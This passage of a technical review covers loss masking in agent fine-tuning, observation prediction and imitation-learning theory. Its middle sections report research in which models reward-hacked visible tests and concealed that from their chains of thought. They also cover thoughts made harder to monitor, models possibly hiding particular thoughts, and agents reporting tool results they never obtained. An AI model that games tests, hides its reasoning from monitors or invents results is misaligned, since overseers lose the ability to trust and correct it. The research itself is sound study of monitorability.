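It is less clear that a weaker shortcut caused the higher scores. Removing the action loss from only 10% of examples raised the ALFWorld score to 0.61, and removing it from 70% gave 0.60. If the action loss did harm in proportion to its weight, larger cuts should have helped more. The students also made five passes over the data, so hiding some of the target actions may instead have raised scores by reducing memorisation. Removing the loss on 30% of the thoughts instead, or lowering the weight of every action to 0.7, would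 help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Two opposite masks

This remedy removes the loss from action tokens, where the masked-thought loss keeps it. Sandha and colleagues, who trained Smaug-Nemotron-3.5, and Ouajdi and colleagues, who wrote their rationales after the tool calls, both kept the loss on actions and removed it from thoughts.

Both approaches can be right because they address different problems. Removing the loss on thoughts protects a student that already reasons well from imitating worse or unfamiliar reasoning. Removing some of the loss on actions is meant to keep a student from learning to choose actions without using its thoughts. This second approach makes sense only if the thoughts in the data are worth learning, and here GPT-5.4 wrote them while acting. It is also a much smaller change, since 70% of examples keep their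 action loss.

The explanations behind the two masks are harder to reconcile. If the action loss strengthens the direct route, training on actions alone should make a student's thoughts less influential, even if the student still writes them. Sandha and colleagues found that the length of the thoughts hardly changed, but length would not reveal this loss of influence. Training on actions alone could also have the opposite effect, because a teacher's thought that names the next command gives the student practice in following thoughts. Comparing direct and reasoned actions before and after masked-thought training would show which effect is larger, but none of these studies did this.

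### Other reasons a thought can help

When an agent does better with thoughts than without them, the reasoning in the thoughts may not be the cause. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) raises this objection to ReAct-style prompting. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of this paper and an earlier one by the same researchers, some of the apparent gains may depend on how the prompt is built and how closely its worked examples resemble the task. Similarly, in the early ALFWorld experiments of Yao and colleagues, the prompts with thoughts may have been better demonstrations for reasons unrelated to the agent's own reasoning.

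The objection applies less directly to fine-tuned agents, whose prompts usually contain no worked examples. Liu and colleagues compared the same student in the same situation with and without a thought, so a difference in examples cannot explain why its actions were better with one. However, their comparison may overstate the value of thinking, because the student had always written a thought before its actions in training, so the format without one was unfamiliar.

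A thought might also help just by giving the model more tokens to process before it acts. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from writing filler text, which is evidence against this, although that experiment used arithmetic problems instead of agent tasks. Thoughts might also help by serving as notes. The web agents in *TimeWarp* probably benefited from writing down a price before leaving the page, which requires memory more than reasoning. Such a note can still decide a later action, but testing only the next action would miss this effect.

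A task's similarity to familiar ones may matter for trained agents too. Liu and colleagues found that reasoned actions were only slightly better than direct ones on unfamiliar tasks. An agent most needs to work out something new on these tasks, so the small advantage suggests that the student had learned the usual next steps better than how to reason about new situations.

### Forcing information through the thought

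Some newer methods try to make the thought carry the information that determines the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide a response into a prompt $P$, a thought $C$ and an answer $A$, and set three conditions for a faithful thought:

- It is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the thought is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
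- It is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

An agent can meet the first condition but not the last if it writes a full justification for a command it would have chosen anyway. A thought is incomplete if it omits a hint that influenced the answer.

Jia and colleagues tested four changes to reinforcement learning. Each alters only how the update is calculated, and the model generates responses and receives rewards as usual.

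| Method | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can attend to the prompt, but the update does not reinforce these connections |
| CoT Gradient | Only the thought's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights |
| FACT | The training program disturbs the model's representation of the prompt in a direction that raises the loss |

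In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often. To test whether these mentions affected the answer, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the thought. After ordinary training, the answer depended more on the prompt than on the thought. After training with either mask or with CoT Gradient, it depended on the thought about as much as on the prompt, or more.

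Another experiment rewarded models for repairing code until it passed a visible set of tests. The models learned to cheat by using a table of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the table in their thoughts. Three of the methods, but not the gradient mask, made them reveal it far more often. This made the cheating easier to monitor, but none of the methods stopped it.

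CoT Gradient also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints. When Jia and colleagues later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did. But it kept mentioning the hinted values in about 90% of these cases, while the ordinarily trained model mentioned them less and less as training progressed. Both models were equally accurate without hints.

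Completeness is harder to achieve with an agent. For full completeness in the `stats.py` run, the thought would have to contain all the code that the edit reuses, and in a larger repair it might have to repeat whole files. The two attention masks also need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, and Jia and colleagues could not run them on the 7-billion-parameter model. CoT Gradient avoids this memory requirement and could in principle apply to the action loss in SFT, but Jia and colleagues tested it only with reinforcement learning.

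In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a different objective, which rewards thoughts for being informative about the model's own output and requires no labels or monitor. They applied it to three models whose thoughts had become harder to monitor because of compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three.

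*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an objective of this kind can also reward the wrong information. A thought that only states the next command is very informative about that command, but doesn't tell a monitor why the model chose it. The model might also learn to write informative thoughts in general and still be able to hide particular ones. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats avoiding this as a separate aim that no training objective can guarantee. Training without the monitor at least gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

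### What fine-tuning does to monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: what it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the content of its thoughts when asked (controllability). Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes raise the first measure, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise the second. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their thoughts as they become more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect.

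The finding about controllability is relevant to synthetic trajectories because they are model-generated data. The direct actions of Liu and colleagues are in effect the other measure applied to agents. Their results suggest that SFT on trajectories also increases what an agent can do without written reasoning, at least on tasks similar to its training. A monitor could still be useful, because an agent may have to reason in writing before a long and unfamiliar series of actions.

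Different kinds of training seem to affect controllability differently. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that fine-tuning could raise it by an average of 5.9% on a different test from the one the training data was based on. The increase was 5.0% after METR removed an instruction type that closely resembled one in the other test. METR considers the effect unclear for agents that work over many turns.

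SFT can also make thoughts easier to monitor if the thoughts in the training text explain how the model used or rejected information added to a question, such as a suggested answer. Fu and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and instructed it to give these explanations. They screened its responses and then trained the student on them without the instructions, with loss on both thoughts and answers. This generally improved their measures of monitorability. The teacher did not see the reference answers, which reduces the risk that its thoughts contain knowledge the student could not have.

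Such improvements are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a misleading hint raises the rate of a bad action from 20% to 50%, and a monitor flags half of the bad actions that follow the hint. At least 60% of those actions would not have happened without the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor might catch from 17% to 83% of the bad actions that the hint caused. Fu and colleagues therefore report scores based on both limits. In one test of a different training method, the upper score rose by 12.45 points while the lower fell by 6.22.

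The masked-thought loss cannot teach a student to disclose its reasons in this way, because it does not reward the wording of thoughts. A developer who masks thoughts to protect a student's reasoning therefore has to rely on the student's existing tendency to disclose its reasons, or improve that tendency in a separate training stage.

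## Training the agent to predict what the environment returns

Most developers mask observations, whether or not they train on thoughts, because the policy's likelihood doesn't include the text that the environment returns. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* is a typical recent example. But the network that chooses a command can also learn to predict the command's output, and several papers from 2026 test whether this helps it choose better commands.

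### The case for masking

Observations can take up most of a trajectory. According to Verma, a web agent's SFT data consist mainly of pages and tool results, so an unmasked loss would mostly train the agent to predict text it never has to write. Much of that text is also unpredictable. For example, before `cat stats.py` runs, the student can't reliably predict the code in the file.

Verma's main objection is that training an agent to predict what the environment returns teaches it to "hallucinate the environment". A web agent would write the page or confirmation message it expects instead of calling the tool, and the fault would not show in the loss, which would fall smoothly. Verma's chapters on masking report no experiment that measures this effect.

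The risk that the student writes tool output itself should depend on how the software separates turns. In a chat format, the student ends its action with an end-of-turn marker and the software takes over, so the student can write tool output only if it omits the marker or puts the output inside its own turn. In plain text with labels such as "Observation:", the student may continue past its action and write the result, unless the software stops it at the label. The early ReAct models of Yao and colleagues did well even though their training targets included the text from Wikipedia.

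*Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, a small experiment from 2024, compared the two losses on a planner that describes the next step and picks a tool for it. The planner's prompt contains earlier steps and summaries of their results. The pass rate was 0.88 with loss on both the prompt and the response, 0.85 with the prompt masked, and 0.90 for a GPT-4 planner. Each figure is an average of 12 evaluation runs with a standard error of 0.01, and the difference between the two fine-tuned planners had a p-value of 0.10. Training on the prompt did no visible harm, but the experiment did not count invented results, and the prompt also contained text other than observations.

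Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted how often 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools reported a result without having run any tool. The share of such runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

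Gurram traces most of these cases to the software around the model. The proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of those they wrote an action and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and never ran the action. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. Models do invent results, sometimes frequently, but Gurram did not compare loss masks, so the study neither supports nor refutes Verma's explanation.

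### Learning what an action does

The argument for training the student to predict observations is that some predictions require the same judgment as choosing an action. To predict `5 passed` after the edit to `stats.py`, for example, the student must judge whether the edit handles an empty list and leaves the other behaviour intact. Other observations, such as `stats.py updated`, teach much less because they follow almost any successful edit.

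*Don't Mask the Environment* tests this idea with a method called ActObs, which puts a loss on observations during SFT. The paper uses "action" for everything the agent writes in a turn, thought and commands together, so its baseline is what the earlier sections call the full loss. Let $L_{\text{agent}}$ be the summed loss of the $N_{\text{agent}}$ agent tokens in a trajectory, and $L_{\text{obs}}$ that of its $N_{\text{obs}}$ observation tokens. The training loss is then

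$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{agent}} + \lambda L_{\text{obs}}}{N_{\text{agent}} + \lambda N_{\text{obs}}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the baseline, and ActObs uses $\lambda = 1$. The model already processes the observations as context, so training on them needs no extra data or pass through the network. However, it reduces the weight of the agent's own text in the loss, because the denominator grows with $\lambda$.

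The student models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each trained on one pass through 50,000 terminal trajectories generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens in these trajectories. Each student then trained for 135 steps on 2,392 separate terminal tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same task. This second stage had no loss on observations.

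The table gives results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts per task. Pass@1 is the average success rate per attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts. "Observations first" means training for one pass with loss only on observations, then one pass with loss only on agent tokens.

| Stage | Loss during SFT | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
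|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Agent tokens | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.2 |
| | ActObs | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| | Observations first | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.6 |
| After GRPO | Agent tokens | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 |
| | ActObs | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 27.0 ± 1.3 |
| | Observations first | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.0 |

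After SFT alone, ActObs brought no clear benefit, and the 8B student did slightly worse with it. After reinforcement learning, the 4B student scored 1.6 points higher at pass@1 with ActObs than without it, a difference of almost three standard errors. The 8B student scored 1.3 points lower with ActObs at pass@1 and 3.4 points higher at pass@16, and each difference was a little under two standard errors.

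These errors are also too small. They come from resampling the attempts on a fixed set of tasks, so they leave out variation from the choice of tasks and between training runs. At pass@16, the ActObs student solved 24 tasks and the baseline student solved 21, a difference of 3.4 points. The ActObs student solved five tasks that the baseline student did not, and the baseline student solved two others. If either student were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those seven tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time.

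The better evidence comes from aider-polyglot, a different benchmark with 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages. Before GRPO, the 4B ActObs student was slightly behind the baseline student. After GRPO, it scored 13.9% at pass@1 and the baseline student 9.7%, a gap of more than four standard errors. At 8B, the scores after GRPO were 14.2% and 12.7%, a difference that could be noise.

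At 8B, raising the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1 also raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts after GRPO, from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. Results for neighbouring values of $\lambda$ differ by about one standard error or less. An agent that gets only one attempt at each task would have done best at this size with the observations masked ($\lambda = 0$).

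*Don't Mask the Environment* did not count invented tool results either. Its scores are some indirect evidence that they were not common, since badly formatted responses counted as failures and a student that regularly wrote terminal output instead of commands could hardly have scored so close to the baseline. The student may still have invented results occasionally. Counting invented results for both students, with and without a forced stop after each action, would test Verma's claim directly.

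### What the controls rule out

Training on observations first gave the 8B student as much practice in predicting them as ActObs did, but no advantage after GRPO. Restricting the observation loss to the first 100 of 781 steps did not help either. That student solved 19.1% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 21.0% for the baseline. Exposure to observations is therefore not enough, and the two losses apparently have to run together until SFT ends.

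Other controls changed the observations themselves. These scores are for the 8B student after SFT.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on agent tokens only | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 18.2 ± 0.8 |
| ActObs | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 16.1 ± 0.8 |
| ActObs with observations from other trajectories | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 9.0 ± 1.2 |
| ActObs with unrelated production logs | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 16.9 ± 1.5 |
| ActObs with repetitive lines filtered out | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 13.5 ± 1.3 |
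| Loss on observations only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper concludes from the shuffled observations that actions must be paired with their real results. However, a language model normally reads the same tokens it is trained to predict, so shuffling would also have changed what the student read before its next action. The student may have learned to ignore feedback, whether or not it was trained to predict that feedback. Consistent with this, the student trained on shuffled observations repeated its last command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for the ordinary ActObs student.

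With the unrelated logs, the score was the same as with ActObs, which complicates the conclusion further. A student can presumably recognise such logs as irrelevant, whereas output from another terminal session looks plausible and misleads it. Neither altered version went through GRPO, the stage at which ActObs had its advantage, so these controls do not show that the advantage depends on predicting the right observations.

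### Orthogonal gradients and retained entropy

*Don't Mask the Environment* explains the delayed effect by comparing two gradients at successive checkpoints, $g_{\text{act}}$ for the loss on agent tokens and $g_{\text{obs}}$ for the loss on observations. It tracks their cosine similarity $c$ and the ratio of their norms, $r = \lVert g_{\text{obs}} \rVert / \lVert g_{\text{act}} \rVert$. At the start of SFT, $c$ was 0.83, so a step that improved one kind of prediction also improved the other. Within 10 to 20 steps, $c$ had dropped to the level of noise, so the gradients were nearly orthogonal.

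From then on, training on agent tokens no longer taught the student about observations. The ratio $r$ grew to about 41, because the agent loss was nearly flat while the observation loss remained steep. With ActObs, $r$ stayed near 0.5. The baseline student also became worse than the original model at predicting terminal output, but the ActObs student did not.

Orthogonality alone does not account for that decline. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the agent loss changes the observation loss by about

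$$-\eta\, g_{\text{obs}} \cdot g_{\text{act}} = -\eta\, r\, c\, \lVert g_{\text{act}} \rVert^2,$$

which is zero when $c = 0$. But a large $r$ magnifies small conflicts. With $r = 41$ and $c = -0.01$, the observation loss would rise by 0.41 for every unit by which the agent loss fell. Hundreds of such steps could erode what the model knew about terminals, even though no single measurement of $c$ would stand out.

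The other part of the explanation is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on a few successful command sequences, which helps a single attempt but makes repeated attempts more alike. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs student had an entropy of 0.779 on its own runs, compared with 0.716 for the baseline student. The extra entropy was mostly in the later parts of commands, such as options and file paths.

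One task shows how this can help. The agent had to boot a virtual machine to a login prompt, but the default memory of 128 MiB was too small. In its successful attempt, the ActObs student varied the launch settings, tried several memory sizes and ended with 1,024 MiB. No baseline attempt solved the task.

Random variation does not have the same effect. Raising the baseline student's sampling temperature from 0.60 to 0.64, which makes generation more random, raised its entropy to match the ActObs student's but did not help it solve any additional tasks. Entropy alone also predicts success poorly. After SFT, the shuffled student had almost the same entropy as the ActObs student but less than half its pass@1. The measurements fit the proposed explanation, but no experiment isolates the loss of terminal knowledge as the cause of the weaker results after GRPO.

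### Observation loss during reinforcement learning

A related method moves the loss to the later stage. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add it to GRPO, so the student predicts the results of its own commands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{obs}}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}), \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

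The set $\mathcal{O}'$ contains the terminal output except for standard format warnings, which the model memorised within about 60 steps. The extra term lets the student learn from failed attempts, which were often more than 85% of all attempts for Qwen3-8B. The table shows pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts per task.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
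| Qwen3-8B after SFT on about 15,000 trajectories | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

ECHO roughly doubled the scores of the models without agent SFT, from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts at 8B and from 23 to 48 at 14B. It added one success for the model that had first imitated a teacher, although it raised that model's score from 63.5% to 73.1% on 100 tasks like those used in training. Part of what imitation teaches may be familiarity with terminals, which ECHO can also teach. *Don't Mask the Environment* found a similar pattern when it applied ECHO to its 8B baseline student. Pass@1 was 9.6% with ECHO and 12.3% with plain GRPO, while pass@16 was 25.8% with ECHO and 23.6% with plain GRPO.

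ECHO also made the models better at predicting terminal output in another model's runs, while GRPO alone barely changed this. At the higher weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour whose output was easy to predict. SFT can use $\lambda = 1$ without this problem, perhaps because the teacher's commands are fixed, so the student cannot drift towards commands with predictable output during training.

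For very small models, the benefit can appear right after SFT. *Antares* (2026) trains agents to search a code repository for the files containing a security flaw. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of reported files that are correct with the share of vulnerable files found.

| Loss added to SFT | 350M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Observation tokens, as in ECHO | 0.076 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
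| Similar internal representations for similar kinds of output | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.198 |

The gain from predicting observations shrank as the models grew, which may be why ActObs found no gain after SFT at 4B and 8B. The third method did better at every size. It trains the model to represent, for example, all directory listings similarly, without reproducing their exact file names. *Antares* argues that exact prediction rewards learning details that do not carry over to another codebase.

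### Gains without correct predictions

When training on observations helps, better prediction may not be the reason. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to reason about an action and predict the next observation. They used one of three rewards: how closely the prediction matched the true observation, how closely it matched an observation from a different step, or a coin flip. They then tested the models on household tasks in ALFWorld.

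| Reward | Correct predictions | pass@1, actions listed | pass@64, actions listed | pass@1, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

Most of the improvement remained when the models were trained to predict incorrect observations. Of the three trained models, the one trained on true observations had the best single-attempt results when the prompt listed the available actions, but the worst when it did not. All three compared more candidate actions in their thoughts and got stuck in loops less often, so the training seems to have changed how they reasoned and acted more than what they knew about the environment.

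This experiment rewarded whole predictions during reinforcement learning, while ActObs trains on observation tokens during SFT, so the result may not carry over to ActObs. But it shows why the students that *Don't Mask the Environment* trained on shuffled and unrelated observations should also go through GRPO. If they improved as much as the ActObs student, learning what commands do could not explain the improvement.

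Other researchers keep prediction but change its target. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) applies the observation loss to only some of the steps during reinforcement learning, and *Model What Matters* (2026) selects the parts of an observation that the agent's later responses point to. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent first states what it understands about the environment and what remains uncertain, and these statements determine the training targets. This consistently outperformed literal next-observation prediction, though all the trained models were from the Qwen family. Choosing a good target takes more than deleting dull text, since the filtered observations in *Don't Mask the Environment* worked no better than complete ones.

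## Mistakes outside the demonstrated situations

SFT computes the student's loss on histories that the teacher produced. In use, the student's histories include its own actions and mistakes, and the training data may contain nothing similar. A student with a low loss can therefore still fail many long tasks.

### Small errors over many turns

Suppose a student takes a wrong action in 1% of turns and never recovers from one. It completes a 50-turn task $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the time. At an error rate of 2%, it completes the task only 36% of the time. Yet if the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the average action loss rises only from about 0.01 to about 0.02 nats per turn.

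Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classic analysis of this problem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010). A task has $H$ turns, each worth up to one point, and the teacher is deterministic. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student would choose a different action in turn $t$ of the teacher's run, and $\varepsilon$ the average over all turns. Until the student first departs from the teacher, both have the same history, so the first departure falls in turn $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, the student earns nothing from then on and loses $H - t + 1$ points. Its expected shortfall is therefore at most

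$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H - t + 1) \;\le\; H \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon H^2.$$

With a constant error rate of 1%, the first sum is 12.75 points for 50 turns and 50.5 for 100 turns. A student that always recovered in the next turn would lose only 0.5 points over 50 turns and 1 point over 100. Ross and Bagnell showed that quadratic growth can occur even in a three-state environment. If the only reward is one point for completing the task, the bound is $\varepsilon H$, which grows linearly.

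DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) trains the student on histories produced by the student's own actions. The student carries out the task, and at each turn the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. The student's own action takes effect, so the next history includes any mistake. The developer adds these histories, labelled with the teacher's actions, to the dataset and trains the student again. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching collects the same kind of data.

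DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $H$ with $\mu$, the most that a single wrong action can worsen the outcome if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the `stats.py` task, $\mu$ is small for a bad edit, which the teacher can undo in one turn, and large for deleting a file that has no backup.

DAgger needs a live environment and a teacher that is available throughout training. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current variant for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The teacher scores each of the student's steps and can take over to repair an error. The records contain the mistake, the reason it was wrong and the recovery. As the student improves, it stops making easy errors, and the new data concentrate on harder ones.

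### When long tasks need no extra demonstrations

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary SFT can avoid the dependence on task length. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward, $R$ the largest possible total, $\Pi$ the set of policies the student could learn, and $n$ the number of teacher trajectories. If the teacher $\pi^\star$ is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, the student $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss satisfies

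$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, 848 trajectories bring the success rate within 10 points of the teacher's, whether the task takes five turns or 500.

The proof compares whole trajectories, whose distribution SFT fits by maximum likelihood. The teacher and student see the same history until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A student that would rarely disagree with the teacher on the teacher's trajectories therefore rarely disagrees with it on its own.

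This is consistent with the 61% figure, which is calculated from a given error rate per turn. Longer trajectories contain more decisions for the student to learn from, so training on the same number of trajectories can produce a lower error rate per turn. At 500 turns, an error rate of 0.1% per turn again gives a success rate of 61%.

The result requires a set of policies that does not grow with the length of the task. Sharing one network across all turns helps, but longer tasks may also require new skills. Foster and colleagues trained imitators to control a simulated walking figure and to play an Atari game, and performance did not get worse as episodes became longer. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, performance fell as sequences became longer, and the network representing the expert had to become more complex. Long agent tasks are probably more like the bracket task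 than the walking task, since a 50-turn repair usually requires more than repeating a five-turn repair ten times.

Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the teacher during training, including DAgger, can improve on this dependence for every set of policies. Querying the teacher can still help in particular cases. In one example, the teacher's first action follows a rule too complex to learn from a few demonstrations, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second turn. DAgger learns the correction, while imitation from recordings has to learn the complex rule.

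### When the student cannot represent the teacher

A small student may be unable to match a large teacher under any setting of its weights. The same is true of a student that lacks information the teacher had. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that task length then matters again. They use the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, a measure of the difference between two distributions over whole sequences, and look for the smallest factor $C$ in

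$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^\star) \;\le\; C \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi^\star) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

With the log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$ or, in the worst case, be infinite. Smoothing the loss and choosing among students by a special form of cross-validation reduce $C$ to roughly $H$. No objective that sums a separate loss for each step can do better in general, even with data from online methods such as DAgger. An estimator with a constant $C$ exists, but it is impractical to compute.

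A hypothetical example shows how log loss can favor a student that completes fewer tasks. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99% of tasks. On the other 1%, it gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.7% in every turn, a loss of 5 nats. Student B errs in 4% of turns on every task. A's average loss is 0.05 nats per turn and B's is 0.041, so minimizing the SFT loss selects B. If each task lasts 50 turns and the student can't recover from an error, A completes 99% of tasks and B completes 13%.

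Foster and colleagues give a stricter condition that removes the dependence on task length. Some student in the set must be close to the teacher by a measure that heavily penalises assigning far too little probability to the teacher's behaviour, and Student A is not close enough by that measure.

### Thoughts as part of the action

These results change when the imitated action includes the thought. A teacher that samples its thoughts is not deterministic, and the main term of Foster and colleagues' bound becomes proportional to

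$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices change its expected reward. It increases if the teacher sometimes chooses a worse plan, but not if it only rewords a thought. For a pass-or-fail task, $\sigma^2$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's success rate, so this term does not grow with the number of turns. But halving the term takes four times as many trajectories, while halving the deterministic bound takes only twice as many.

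The harder requirement is that the student can represent the teacher, which now includes the wording of every thought. A student that could learn all of the teacher's commands may still be unable to match the teacher's reasoning. Rohatgi and colleagues treat each token as a separate action when they apply their theory to language models. By that count, the 41-step coding runs of Li and colleagues have a horizon of thousands of actions.

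The masked-thought loss doesn't require the student to match the teacher's thoughts, so the guarantee no longer applies. The proof assumes that student and teacher read the same text until they disagree. A student trained with masked thoughts writes its own thought in the first turn and then acts on a context that the loss never covered. Matching the teacher's thoughts is sufficient for the guarantee, but the student may still act well without matching them.

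### What successful runs leave out

A good teacher makes few mistakes, and a success filter removes many of the runs that contain them. Suppose the first edit to `stats.py` had broken another test. The right response might be to read that test or undo the edit, but a run in which the first edit worked contains no example of either. Such examples are valuable because, over 50 turns, a student that errs in 2% of turns but repairs half of its mistakes does about as well as one that errs in 1% and repairs none.

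Developers can generate the missing examples. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) does this for agents that work across several desktop applications. The base model continues a partial run that contains a mistake, with a hint that identifies the wrong step. After eight failed attempts, the hint also includes the observation that conflicts with that step, and after eight more, it also lists the affected rows. If all 24 attempts fail, the teacher gets one attempt. The first continuation that passes the final check becomes the training target, after a further check removes information that came from the hint.

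Deleting the hint's words does not remove its influence on the actions, as with the private thoughts in Zhao and colleagues' data. The harm should be small when the history already contains the conflicting observation, because an attentive agent could have found it there.

A student can be trained to recover from a mistake without being trained to make it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, keeps the faulty beginning of a solution in the context and computes the loss only on the correct continuation.

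### Masking mistakes, selecting steps or keeping everything

Successful agent runs also contain mistakes that the teacher later repaired. *SWE-Lego* (2026), on software repair, keeps these turns as context but excludes them from the loss, which improved results by more than two points. It finds them by searching the terminal output for error messages. Errors from running tests or reproducing a bug do not count as mistakes. In the `stats.py` task, running `pytest` before the edit would print a failure but would still be a sensible first step. The search misses mistakes that cause no immediate error, such as an edit that changes the wrong value.

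In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), masking the loss on wrong thoughts and actions improved a Llama 2 student's overall performance. On familiar ALFWorld games, however, the version trained on the mistakes beat every other agent in the comparison. According to the paper, these games tolerate wrong actions, so a student loses little by exploring more. Shen and colleagues found that unverified coding runs were as useful as verified ones, which also suggests that imperfect data can do little harm.

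In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a study of remote-sensing agents, a hint drawn from earlier failures raised the teacher's success rate during data collection from 23.5% to 69.3%. But the hint steers the teacher away from invalid steps, so the resulting runs probably contain fewer corrected mistakes to learn from.

*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the loss from most turns, whether they are right or wrong. GPT-4o selects at most 30% of the steps in each expert trajectory as critical. These are steps where the agent forms a plan, notices key information, takes a decisive action or corrects an earlier error. The student reads the full trajectory, but the loss covers only the thoughts and actions in the selected steps. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on ten environments from the training data and four others.

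| Steps with loss | Training environments | Other environments |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Critical 30% | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Random 30% | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| Non-critical 30% | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| The 30% hardest for the student to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

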